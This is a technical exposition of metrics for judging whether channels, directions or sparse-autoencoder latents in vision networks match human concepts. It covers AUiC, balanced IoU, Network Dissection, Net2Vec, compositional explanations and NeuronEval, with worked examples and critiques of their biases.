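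or twice the average amount by which the channels exceed 0.5. Take a layer of three channels:

| Best balanced IoU | Excess over 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 |

The average excess is 0.50/3 = 0.167, and the AUiC is 0.33. One perfect channel and two useless ones would also give 0.33, as would three mediocre channels at 0.67 each. AUiC alone does not distinguish a layer with a few clean detectors from a layer with many poor ones.

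The integral starts at 0.5 because a mask that ignores the image can come close to that value. Suppose a concept covers a share $p$ of all pixels. A mask that covers every pixel has a plain IoU of $p$ and a background IoU of 0, so its balanced IoU is $p/2$. An empty mask has a balanced IoU of $(1-p)/2$, and neither value can exceed 0.5. The same limit holds for a mask that is statistically independent of the concept, as long as the dataset is large enough for the overlaps to be close to their expected values.

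The search can give any channel an empty mask by choosing a threshold above the channel's highest activation. Every channel therefore scores at least 0.495 for a concept that covers 1 per cent of the pixels. A balanced IoU of 0.53 shows weaker agreement than it may appear to, because it adds only 0.06 on a scale where a perfect channel adds 1.

### How concept size still matters

A channel above the limit contributes $2(b_k - 0.5)$ to the average, which equals its plain IoU plus its background IoU minus 1. This makes it possible to check the third requirement. Suppose a channel's mask is as large as the concept and covers half of it. The plain IoU is then 1/3 for a concept of any size, but the contribution to AUiC is not:

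| Share of pixels with the concept | Plain IoU | Background IoU | Balanced IoU | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 10 per cent | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| 50 per cent | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The last row is reasonable because a random mask over half the image would also cover half of such a concept. Balancing thus corrects for chance, and it mainly reduces the contribution of large concepts. Small concepts contribute nearly the same amount as under plain IoU.

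Losch and colleagues justify balancing with the example of a two-pixel annotation where the mask marks one correct pixel and one wrong one. Plain IoU is only 1/3, and they argue that such noise lowers the scores of small concepts too much. In an image of 10,000 pixels, balanced IoU raises the figure to 0.67, but subtracting 0.5 brings the contribution back to 0.33, so small annotations are as sensitive to single pixels as before.

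### Stability

The fitted threshold can hide activity below it. A channel may be highest on wheels and moderately active on windows and signs. With a high threshold its mask contains only the wheels, but the later layers also receive the weaker values. Losch and colleagues therefore add a second score, the stability $S$. They keep the channel's best concept and integrate the balanced IoU over the thresholds, which gives $\Lambda_k = \int b_{k,c^*}(\theta)\,d\theta$. Putting $\Lambda_k$ in place of $b_k$ in the formula for AUiC, and dividing by AUiC, yields

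$$S = \frac{\sum_k \max(0,\; \Lambda_k - 0.5)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; b_k - 0.5)}.$$

Suppose the thresholds run from 0 to 1, and a channel scores 0.90 on half of this range and 0.60 on the other half. Then $\Lambda_k$ is 0.75, and the channel keeps 0.25 out of its excess of 0.40. For a layer of such channels, $S$ is 0.63.

Averaged over the datasets, $S$ was between 0.03 and 0.10 for the original layers at three depths, and between 0.05 and 0.10 for bottlenecks trained on concept labels. For the unsupervised bottlenecks, whose channels take only the values 0 and 1, $S$ was between 0.94 and 0.95. Most of this difference comes from the output format, because a channel with two values has the same mask at every threshold between them, whether or not the mask matches a nameable concept. Passing an ordinary channel through a steep step function at its fitted threshold would leave its AUiC contribution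 unchanged and bring its stability close to 1.

Stability is still informative when the network uses the two-valued output, because the later layers then receive no weak responses that an observer might overlook. But it can't replace alignment. Losch and colleagues tested a supervised bottleneck with a softmax, which turns the channel values at each location into shares that add up to 1. The softmax doubled the bottleneck's stability to 0.20 but reduced its AUiC to 0.07, a third of the earlier value.

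$S$ also depends on the range of thresholds, which Losch and colleagues do not state. If a single extreme activation widens the range, most thresholds produce almost empty masks, and the average falls towards 0.5 or below even for a channel that separates its concept well.

### Where AUiC and Network Dissection disagree

Bau and colleagues give a one-hot code, in which exactly one variable is active at a time, as an example of a fully interpretable representation, but the threshold rule in their method, Network Dissection, fails on such a code. Losch and colleagues applied Network Dissection and the AUiC procedure to a 25-channel unsupervised bottleneck in PSPNet, where each channel is either on or off. Network Dissection, with its default settings, assigned a concept to 4 channels, while AUiC assigned one to 20.

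The cause is the fixed 0.5 per cent cutoff. If a channel is on at 3 per cent of the locations, its top 0.5 per cent of values are all 1, so the threshold is 1. Losch and colleagues mark only values above the threshold, so the mask is empty. The original formula of Network Dissection also marks values equal to the threshold. That would solve the problem for this channel, but not for one that is on at fewer than 0.5 per cent of the locations.

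This comparison shows that Network Dissection needs recalibration for one-hot layers, as Losch and colleagues say, but it is weaker evidence that 20 of the channels are well aligned. Network Dissection requires a plain IoU of 0.04, whereas the natural cut-off for AUiC is a balanced IoU of 0.5. If a concept covers 0.1 per cent of the pixels, a channel with a plain IoU of only 0.01 can pass the AUiC cut-off.

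A second comparison used a supervised bottleneck in PSPNet, where the intended concept of every channel is known. The two best matches for four of its channels were:

| Concept used in training | Matches by plain IoU | Matches by balanced IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | torso 0.07, painted 0.06 | person 0.57, hair 0.55 |
| Lamp shade | painted 0.07, brown 0.06 | shade 0.58, lamp 0.53 |
| Foot | torso 0.07, black 0.05 | person 0.53, foot 0.53 |
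| Wood | brown 0.07, painted 0.07 | wood 0.53, floor 0.52 |

Losch and colleagues attribute labels such as "painted" to concept size. In Broden, "painted" covers an average of 1,087.5 pixels per image, compared with 93.8 for "hair". The balanced scores give the channels more sensible names, although the hair channel's best match is still "person".

However, the figures do not show that balancing alone made the difference. A balanced IoU of 0.55 for "hair" means the plain and background IoUs add up to 1.10. The background IoU is at most 1, so the plain IoU for "hair" must have been at least about 0.10 at the fitted threshold, which is more than the 0.07 listed for "torso". The plain scores must therefore come from different thresholds or a different way of averaging. The table compares two whole procedures, so part of the improvement may come from the fitted threshold.

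The threshold also mattered in a third test, on a supervised bottleneck in MS-OCRNet. The probing dataset had no labels for eyes, ears or backs. With fitted thresholds, the eye and ear channels matched "head" and the back channel matched "torso", the closest concepts available. With Network Dissection's thresholds, the eye and back channels matched "leg" and the ear channel matched "torso". Neither method named the arm channel correctly, even though "arm" was one of the available concepts.

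### Cityscapes-Parts

Losch and colleagues made the probing dataset for that test themselves. Most Broden images do not show street scenes, and the standard Cityscapes labels do not cover parts of objects, so a channel for wheels would have no correct label among the 19 classes. Their dataset, Cityscapes-Parts, contains 100 randomly selected Cityscapes images from outside the test set, densely annotated with 40 concepts.

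The labels divide vehicles, including bicycles, into parts such as wheel, headlight, window, mirror, seat and body. They divide people into head, torso, arms and legs, and trees into trunk and crown. The road labels distinguish plain surface, cobbles and markings. Other labels cover things that often block the view of a building, such as advertisements. *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, an earlier and shorter account by Losch, Fritz and Schiele, used only 11 coarsely annotated images with 38 concepts.

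One hundred images is a small sample for fitting a threshold to each channel-concept pair. Three of the 40 concepts appear in ten images or fewer, so a match with one of them may depend on only a few objects. The segmentation networks may also have been trained on some of the images. Losch and colleagues report AUiC on Broden and the 19 Cityscapes classes as well as on Cityscapes-Parts, so their results depend less on this small dataset.

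### What can raise AUiC without better alignment

Each channel is assigned its best concept independently of the other channels. Twenty channels that all detect road with a balanced IoU of 0.90 therefore give an AUiC of 0.80, the same as twenty channels that each detect a different concept at the same IoU. A person inspecting the first layer would learn only where the road is. Network Dissection's count of unique detectors has its own problems, but it does distinguish these two cases.

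AUiC is an average over channels, so narrow layers also have an advantage. A layer with 50 perfect channels and 950 that match nothing scores 0.05. Removing the 950 raises the score to 1, although the other 50 are unchanged. Rewarding smaller layers fits the aim of giving an observer less to examine, but it means that a comparison between a layer of 1,024 channels and one of a few dozen reflects the number of channels as well as their quality.

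The score also depends on which channels are averaged. At stage 4, a middle layer, only 18 of 50 channels in PSPNet's unsupervised bottleneck were ever active, and 12 of 50 in MS-OCRNet's. Counting all 50 would limit AUiC to 0.36 and 0.24 respectively, but Losch and colleagues report values close to 0.6 at this depth, so they evidently leave out channels that are never active.

Another problem is that the score is computed on the same images used to choose the threshold and the concept. Because the search keeps the best result among many thresholds and up to 729 concepts, some of the measured overlap will be due to chance. These chance gains do not cancel out across channels, because the formula replaces every negative excess with zero. The remedy, which is routine for classifiers, is to choose the threshold and the concept on one set of images and measure the overlap on another.

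The list of concepts also affects the score. Adding a concept to the same images can raise a channel's best balanced IoU but never lower it, so longer lists tend to give higher scores. The concepts' level of detail matters even more. Suppose cars cover 7 per cent of the pixels, wheels make up 5 per cent of the car area, and a channel is active on exactly these wheels. If "wheel" is on the list, the channel contributes 1. If the list contains only whole objects, the channel's plain IoU with "car" is 0.05 and its background IoU is 0.93. The sum is below 1, so the channel contributes 0.

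A low AUiC may therefore mean only that the channels and the concept list divide the scene differently. The ranking of the bottlenecks also depends on the list. The unsupervised ones do best on the Cityscapes classes, which they learn from the segmentation task, while the supervised ones do best on Broden, which shares its sources with their training labels.

It is also unclear what AUiC an untrained network would have. Losch and colleagues compare their bottlenecks with trained networks and with plain bottlenecks that have no special training, but neither the 2021 paper nor *Semantic Bottleneck Layers* scores a network with random weights. Such a network would probably score above zero, because Broden includes colours and a channel that only follows brightness would overlap with "black" or "white". In street scenes, such a channel could also match the sky. Without a random-weight control,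 which researchers have since used for sparse features, a value such as 0.05 for an ordinary layer is hard to interpret. The large gaps between bottlenecks and ordinary layers are less affected, provided the comparison uses the same concepts.

### Later versions of the score

Losch's doctoral thesis, *Improving Trustworthiness of Deep Learning via Inspectable and Robust Representations* (2024), includes AUiC again. Outside this group, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas adapted the idea to image classifiers in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023). They scored directions, which are weighted combinations of channels, as well as the original channels. They chose each direction's concept on a training part of Broden and then measured its plain IoU, $\varphi_k$, on a validation part, so that they didn't choose and score the concept on the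 same images.

Their first score, $S^1$, integrates the number of directions whose $\varphi_k$ exceeds a cut-off, as the cut-off runs from 0 to 1. This integral equals the sum of all the $\varphi_k$, by the same argument as for AUiC. The second score, $S^2$, integrates the number of distinct concepts above the cut-off. It equals the sum of the highest $\varphi_k$ for each concept assigned to at least one direction. If two directions detect wheels with IoUs of 0.5 and 0.4, and a third detects sky with 0.3, then $S^1$ is 1.2 and $S^2$ is 0.8, because $S^2$ counts only the better wheel detector.

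Doumanoglou and colleagues do not divide by the number of directions, because they want to compare sets of different sizes in absolute terms. This reverses the bias of AUiC, since extra directions with weak matches lower AUiC but raise $S^1$.

The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders. In a VGG16 classifier, the 512 original channels had a higher $S^1$ than 660 directions trained on labelled objects and parts, but a far lower $S^2$, because each trained direction stood for a different concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that several channels can share one concept and cover different examples of it, which raises $S^1$ but leaves fewer channels for other concepts.

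The disagreement is even larger in work by Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. They compared the last convolutional layer's original channels in an EfficientNet classifier with two other sets of directions. One came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The other came from their own method, which learns directions without concept labels. Each set had 1,280 members:

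| Set | $S^1$ | $S^2$ | Average precision of a detector | Detectors active per location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 35.94 | 7.09 | 0.56 | 5.44 |
| PCA directions | 48.01 | 3.12 | 0.28 | 26.71 |
| Learned directions | 40.38 | 19.12 | 0.74 | 1.65 |

Precision is the share of the locations a detector marks that contain its concept. PCA has the highest $S^1$, even though its detectors are wrong at most of the locations they mark and about 27 of them are active at once. Its average IoU is only 0.04, but 1,280 small overlaps add up to a high score. Dividing by the number of directions, as AUiC does, would not change the ranking, because all three sets are the same size. Starting the integral at the level of a constant mask would remove some of the weakest matches, but it would not penalise directions for sharing a concept. Only $S^2$ shows that the PCA directions cover far fewer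 concepts than the learned ones.

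## Concepts spread over several channels, and channels that mix several concepts

Every score described so far measures a layer along its channels. To test whether this choice is justified, Bau and colleagues measured the same layer along other axes.

### A random rotation

One experiment tested whether training favours axes that match concepts, using the 256 channels of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. Earlier work had suggested that random weighted sums of channels are as easy to name as the channels themselves. If so, a random change of axes would leave the number of unique detectors about the same, whereas the number should fall if training does favour such axes.

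Network Dissection created new axes by filling a 256×256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and making its columns perpendicular and of length 1. The resulting matrix $Q$ turns the 256 channel values at each location into 256 new values, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. The squared weights in each sum add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 and no old channel dominates. The new channels had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original ones. For partial rotations $Q^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew.

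The rotation does not affect accuracy if the later layers first undo it. Write $f(x)$ for the activations of conv5 on image $x$ and $g$ for the later layers, and replace $g$ with $g'(r) = g(Q^T r)$, where $r = Qf(x)$. Then

$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x)),$$

because $Q^TQ$ is the identity matrix. Yet the original network has five times as many unique detectors, so a network can lose most of its alignment without losing any accuracy.

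The proof only covers layers that are rotations of each other, so it does not show that every layer could become aligned without losing segmentation accuracy. If a layer represents more concepts than it has channels, no rotation gives each concept its own channel, and better alignment then requires changing what the layer represents. The experiment compares trained channels only with random axes, so some other set of axes might match concepts even better.

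### Why channels differ from other axes

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trace the special role of channels to the activation function. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero separately in each channel. Suppose a layer mixes its channel values $y$ with an invertible matrix $A$ just before this step. A fixed linear map $B$ can account for the mixing afterwards only if

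$$\text{ReLU}(Ay) = B\,\text{ReLU}(y) \quad \text{for all } y.$$

Godfrey and colleagues prove that this works only when $A$ reorders the channels and multiplies each by a positive number.

A rotation fails the condition even with two channels. If the wheel and foliage values $(w, v)$ are $(1, -1)$ in one case and $(1, -3)$ in another, ReLU turns both into $(1, 0)$. If the layer first rotates them into $a = (w+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (w-v)/\sqrt{2}$, ReLU gives $(0, 1.41)$ in the first case and $(0, 2.83)$ in the second. No fixed $B$ can turn $(1, 0)$ into both of these results. This problem does not arise in the experiment of Bau and colleagues, because the later layers undo the rotation before they do anything else.

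Godfrey and colleagues tested how mixing channels affects accuracy in a five-layer network for small photographs. They applied either a random rotation or a random reordering and rescaling to the channels just before a ReLU, froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest. Rotations reduced accuracy more than reordering and rescaling did.

They also repeated the rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the share of channels that matched a concept fell as the rotation grew. It did not fall in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function there. This fits the theory, although both networks without the activation function had far fewer matching channels before any rotation, so the share had less room to fall. Scoring single channels is therefore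 better justified in ReLU layers than at the output of a ConvNeXt block. The same caution probably applies to the patch vectors of a vision transformer, which also don't pass through an activation function at the end of each block.

### Net2Vec: several channels for one concept

A concept that has no good channel of its own may still have a good combination of channels. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learned such combinations for the 682 Broden concepts with location labels. They thresholded each channel at its top 0.5 per cent, as in Network Dissection, and fitted one weight per channel:

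$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\, \mathbf{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A pixel belongs to the predicted mask if $M$ exceeds 1/2, which happens when the weighted sum is positive. Suppose channel $a$ exceeds its threshold on wheels and foliage, and channel $b$ only on wheels. With weights of 1 and −1, the sum is 1 on foliage and 0 elsewhere, so the pair responds only to foliage, though neither channel does.

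Fong and Vedaldi used training images both to fit the weights and to choose the best single channel for comparison. They measured the IoU on validation images, so the advantage of the combinations cannot come simply from fitting hundreds of weights to noise. For AlexNet, the table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single channel. The classification task was only to decide whether an image contained the concept.

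| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6 per cent | 87.8 per cent |
| 2 | 86.8 per cent | 90.2 per cent |
| 3 | 84.0 per cent | 85.0 per cent |
| 4 | 82.3 per cent | 87.9 per cent |
| 5 | 75.7 per cent | 88.1 per cent |

Most of the segmentation failures involved concepts with only 10 to 100 training images, where the weights overfitted, or objects smaller than 1 per cent of the image, which are hard to learn from coarse maps. The decline in segmentation therefore does not mean that single channels come to represent concepts on their own in deep layers.

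Most concepts needed only some of the 256 channels in conv5. When Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights, segmentation was best with 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Adding more channels for parts and materials made the masks worse, probably because training became less stable.

Individual channels also represented several concepts. About 15 per cent of first-layer channels were each the best single channel for at least 20 concepts. In conv5, one channel responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. It may have a coherent meaning, "animal torso", that is missing from the list of concepts.

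Combining channels raised the scores two- to fourfold in networks trained on human labels and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them. Bau and colleagues had found few object detectors in networks trained without labels. Net2Vec suggests that these networks contain more information about objects than the detector counts indicate, but that it is spread over more channels.

The segmentation scores can be too high for both single channels and combinations, because the fitting and scoring use only images that contain the concept. A combination for "dog" is therefore not penalised for marking cats in images without dogs. It may well mark them, since the weights for "dog" and "cat" had a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical directions. The IoU values are not comparable with those of Network Dissection, which also counts false alarms in images without the concept.

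### Compositional explanations: several concepts for one channel

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the single channel and made its label more flexible. They described each channel with a logical formula such as "water OR river" and looked for the formula with the highest IoU. Trying every formula would take too long, so they used a beam search:

1. Compute the IoU of the channel's mask with every single concept and keep the ten best concepts.
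2. Extend each of them with every other concept, using AND, OR or AND NOT.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

One channel had an IoU of 0.14 with "water" and 0.08 with "river". The formula "water OR river" reached 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" reached 0.16.

Mu and Andreas applied the search to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using 1,105 concepts. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. For some channels, the formula corrected a misleading name. Network Dissection labelled one channel "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the channel responds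 to sports grounds more generally.

They then inspected 128 channels by hand and judged that 69 per cent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Among the 88 meaningful channels, 50 had related words in their formulas and 10 detected a narrower version of a Broden concept. The other 28 had a common visual theme for which Broden has no word. One channel, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", detected vertical rails.

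Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to test whether better-explained channels go with better predictions, measuring the network's accuracy on the inputs where each channel was active. In the scene network, accuracy tended to be higher for channels with a higher IoU (correlation 0.31). In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, because the easily described units followed crude rules, such as reacting to particular words. A good match with a formula can therefore identify a flaw as well as a useful feature.

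### How formulas gain overlap

A longer formula can raise the IoU even if the channel does not represent the added concept. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, provide a decomposition that makes this easy to see. Let $N$ be the number of pixels in the channel's mask, $I$ the number of these that satisfy the formula, and $E$ the number of pixels outside the mask that satisfy it. Then

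$$\text{IoU} = \frac{I}{N + E}.$$

Now add a concept with OR, and let it bring $i$ new pixels inside the mask and $e$ new pixels outside. The IoU rises if

$$\frac{I+i}{N+E+e} > \frac{I}{N+E}, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad \frac{i}{e} > \text{IoU}.$$

A channel with an IoU of 0.06 therefore scores higher when we add any concept that brings 7 pixels inside the mask for every 100 outside. Since the mask covers only 0.5 per cent of all pixels, a concept unrelated to the channel would bring about half a pixel per 100. A common concept is unlikely to exceed that rate more than tenfold by chance, but a rare one can if the channel happens to be active in one or two of the few images that contain it.

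The search also has about 15 billion candidate formulas of up to three concepts, given three connectives and the 1,198 concepts that La Rosa and Gilpin count in Broden, although many of the formulas are equivalent. Mu and Andreas choose and score the formulas on the same images, so some of the increase from 0.059 to 0.099 may be due to chance. Similarly, an unrelated word in a formula may reveal a channel that mixes concepts, or it may only fit a few images by chance.

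La Rosa and Gilpin point out that the highest attainable IoU would approach 1 if formulas could grow without limit. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, therefore advise against relying on IoU alone. Two of their additional measures are easy to interpret:

- activation coverage, $I/N$, is the share of the channel's mask that the formula accounts for;
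- detection accuracy, $I/(I+E)$, is the share of the formula's pixels that the mask covers.

They also search beyond the top 0.5 per cent of activations, sorting a channel's non-zero activations into clusters from low to high and finding a formula for each cluster. The formulas differ between clusters, so one based on the strongest activations describes only part of what the later layers receive.

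### Optimal searches and open vocabularies

Beam search can discard a partial formula that could be extended into the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin replace it with a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. For each partial formula, they calculate the highest and lowest IoU that its extensions could reach. The search drops a partial formula and all its extensions if their highest possible IoU is below one that another formula is certain to reach.

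With formulas of up to three concepts on Broden, beam search missed the optimal explanation for 9 per cent of channels in a ResNet18, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet. The differences in IoU were small. For the ResNet18 channels where the two searches disagreed, the optimal search raised the average from 0.073 to 0.077. The optimal search took about 96 minutes per channel, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search, whereas guided beam searches took about two minutes. With 25 Cityscapes concepts, which never overlap, the optimal search took less than a tenth of a second.

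The optimal search finds a formula that best fits the annotated images, but two formulas can fit equally well and differ in meaning. For one channel, beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Both have the same IoU because no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. The beam-search formula implies that the channel would ignore such a ball pit, but the dataset cannot confirm this. The optimal search also does not reduce chance matches, because it finds the best fit whether or not the overlap is accidental.

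Hand-made labels are another constraint. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user list any concepts and obtain their masks from CAT-Seg, a model that segments images according to written descriptions. They compared these masks with human annotations on 512 channels of a ResNet18, using five activation ranges and formulas of up to three concepts:

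| Activation range | Masks | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Human | 0.219 | 0.352 | 0.369 |
| Lowest | CAT-Seg | 0.212 | 0.327 | 0.376 |
| Highest | Human | 0.070 | 0.183 | 0.137 |
| Highest | CAT-Seg | 0.079 | 0.214 | 0.139 |

Automatic masks gave similar scores, which makes the method practical for street scenes without part labels. But the scores are only as reliable as CAT-Seg's masks, and even the best formulas left about four fifths of the strongest activations unexplained. Users may also change the list of concepts after seeing the results. This can reveal a missing word, but it adds attempts that the final IoU does not reflect.

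### Sparse autoencoders

Net2Vec needs labels to find its combinations. A sparse autoencoder looks for combinations without labels, by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write it as

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^T (x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^T z + b.$$

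Here $x$ contains the $D$ original features and $z$ the $L$ latents, with $L$ usually much larger than $D$. The function $\sigma$ is now an activation function such as ReLU. Each column of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when a latent becomes active, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active latents, for example

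$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_l |z_l|.$$

Another version, the TopK autoencoder, simply keeps the $K$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

With more latents than channels, each concept could have its own latent, which no rotation allows when concepts outnumber channels. But the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is only approximate, so if the later layers receive it, accuracy is not guaranteed to stay the same, as it is after a rotation. If they still receive $x$, accuracy stays the same, but the latents only describe the layer, and the network does not use their values.

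Nothing in the training objective refers to human concepts, and Klotz and colleagues list three common failures. Their effect on IoU is easy to work out for street scenes:

- **Splitting** divides one concept among several latents. If separate latents cover the wheels of cars, bicycles and lorries, with 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the wheel pixels, the best IoU with "wheel" is 0.60, although none of the latents is ever wrong.
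- **Absorption** leaves gaps in a general latent where a more specific one takes over. A "vehicle" latent may be inactive on buses because a bus latent already represents them. If buses make up 20 per cent of the vehicle pixels, the IoU cannot exceed 0.80, and anyone who relies on the latent will miss every bus.
- **Composition** merges concepts that occur together. If a latent covers riders and bicycles of equal area, its IoU with each is 0.50.

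Klotz and colleagues deal with splitting by matching each concept to a group of latents. They choose the latent that best fits the images with the concept, set aside the images it covers, and look for another latent that fits the rest. They stop when the match no longer improves. These groups consistently matched the annotations better than single latents did, which suggests that splitting is common. However, anyone inspecting the layer then has to examine several latents for one concept.

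Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, try to prevent latents from covering scattered fragments. They work with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text, and group neighbouring image patches that attend to similar content. Part of their extra penalty builds on group sparsity,

$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_i Z_{ij}^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

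where $Z_{ij}$ is the activation of latent $j$ on patch $i$ of a region. If one latent has the value 1 on all four patches of a region, the penalty is 2. If four latents each cover one patch, it is 4. The penalty thus favours latents that fill a whole region, and a further term encourages different regions to use different latents.

At layer 15, the average IoU between latents and image regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594. These values are far higher than the 0.06 or 0.07 typical of channels, but they come from a much easier test. Liao and colleagues pick the latent with the highest IoU for each region in each image, so one latent may represent a bench in one photograph and another latent a bench in the next. Network Dissection requires the same channel to match a concept over the whole dataset. The improvement is also partly expected, because the penalty trains latents to cover coherent regions,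 which raises the score.

### Learned direction pairs

Detecting a concept and adding it to an activation vector may require different directions. Suppose a layer has two channels and represents the presence of a wheel by adding $\alpha$ to channel 1, while changes in lighting add $\beta$ to both channels. The activations are then

$$x = \alpha \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \beta \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\alpha+\beta\\ \beta\end{pmatrix}.$$

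Channel 1 mixes wheels with lighting. Subtracting channel 2 from it recovers $\alpha$ exactly, so the decoding direction is $(1,-1)$, while the encoding direction is $(1,0)$. A channel can therefore score poorly as a detector even if the concept affects only that channel.

Doumanoglou and colleagues learn such pairs without concept labels. Their training objective encourages each location to activate few detectors, each with high confidence, and requires every detector to be active on enough locations. It also encourages the network's class prediction to be uncertain when the activations are shifted to a point where every detector is on the boundary between active and inactive. They derive each encoding direction from how the activation vector varies with the detector's output at locations where the detector is active. They use Network Dissection to name the detectors only after training.

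In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, with 512 directions in each set, the results were:

| | Original channels | PCA directions | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors with IoU above 0.04 | 414 | 180 | 407 |
| Distinct concepts | 204 | 63 | 269 |
| Distinct objects | 43 | 13 | 66 |
| Distinct parts | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| Average IoU | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Average precision of a detector | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
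| Locations with an active detector | 49 per cent | 77 per cent | 86 per cent |

The learned directions gave 407 detectors, slightly fewer than the 414 from the original channels, but they repeat fewer concepts, make fewer false detections and cover more of the images. Of the 407, 236 are named after scenes. Scene labels cover entire images, so those matches are little evidence that a detector locates anything. The advantage was also smaller in VGG16, where precision rose only from 0.58 to 0.62 and the diversity score $S^2$ from 10.3 to 10.8.

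The directions are learned without labels, so they cannot overfit to the concept names. The gain in IoU is therefore less likely to be due to chance than a gain from searching through formulas, although choosing the best name for each detector still leaves some room for chance matches.

Directions that were easier to name did not generally influence the predictions more. When Doumanoglou and colleagues shifted the ResNet18's activations along the encoding directions, the average sensitivity score was 0.63 for the learned directions, 0.69 for the original channels and 0.74 for PCA. They suggest that a direction with a clear meaning affects fewer classes. In VGG16, however, the learned directions had more influence than the channels.

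### Larger dictionaries and chance matches

Enlarging a dictionary can improve its best matches even if the latents are random. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images contain a concept, and each latent is active on 10 images chosen at random. Klotz and colleagues compare latents and concepts with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where the counts now refer to images. Among 500 random latents, the best one usually hits two of the ten images, which gives an F1 of 0.20. Among 30,000, the best usually hits three, for an F1 of 0.30. Matching groups of latents increases the effect. If a further latent hits two of the seven remaining images, the pair marks 20 images, five of them correctly, and the F1 rises to 0.33.

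Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score that an untrained autoencoder with the same number of latents gets under the same matching procedure. The correction works best if trained and untrained latents are active about equally often, because how often a latent is active also affects the overlap expected by chance. In their experiments, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but their latents tended to respond less reliably when an image was edited to change only the named concept. A similar baseline for compositional explanations would run the same formula search on an untrained network to show how much of the gain from longer formulas depends on training.

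## Checks with altered labels, known channels and resampled images

IoU, balanced IoU, AUC and F1 can each favour a different name for the same channel. To find out which measure to trust, researchers need cases where they already know the right name. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, built such cases to test 18 measures, most of them from earlier studies of channels.

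### One framework for 18 metrics

Their framework, NeuronEval, describes an evaluation with two vectors of equal length. The activation vector $a$ contains the channel's activation on each input. The concept vector $c$ contains 1 for every input that has the concept and 0 for every other input, or a probability if raters or another model supply the labels. A metric is a function $s(a,c)$. Some metrics need activations of 0 or 1, so the researcher first sets the highest activations to 1 and the rest to 0. For IoU this gives

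$$s_{\text{IoU}}(a,c) = \frac{a \cdot c}{\lVert a \rVert_1 + \lVert c \rVert_1 - a \cdot c},$$

where $a \cdot c$ counts the inputs on which both vectors are 1, and $\lVert a \rVert_1$ and $\lVert c \rVert_1$ count the ones in each vector. In Network Dissection the inputs are pixels, and in INVERT they are whole images. Because both fit the same form, Oikarinen and colleagues can change the metric and keep everything else the same.

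Their introductory example has six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A channel is active only on pets, so $a = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$. Four possible names for it score as follows:

| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

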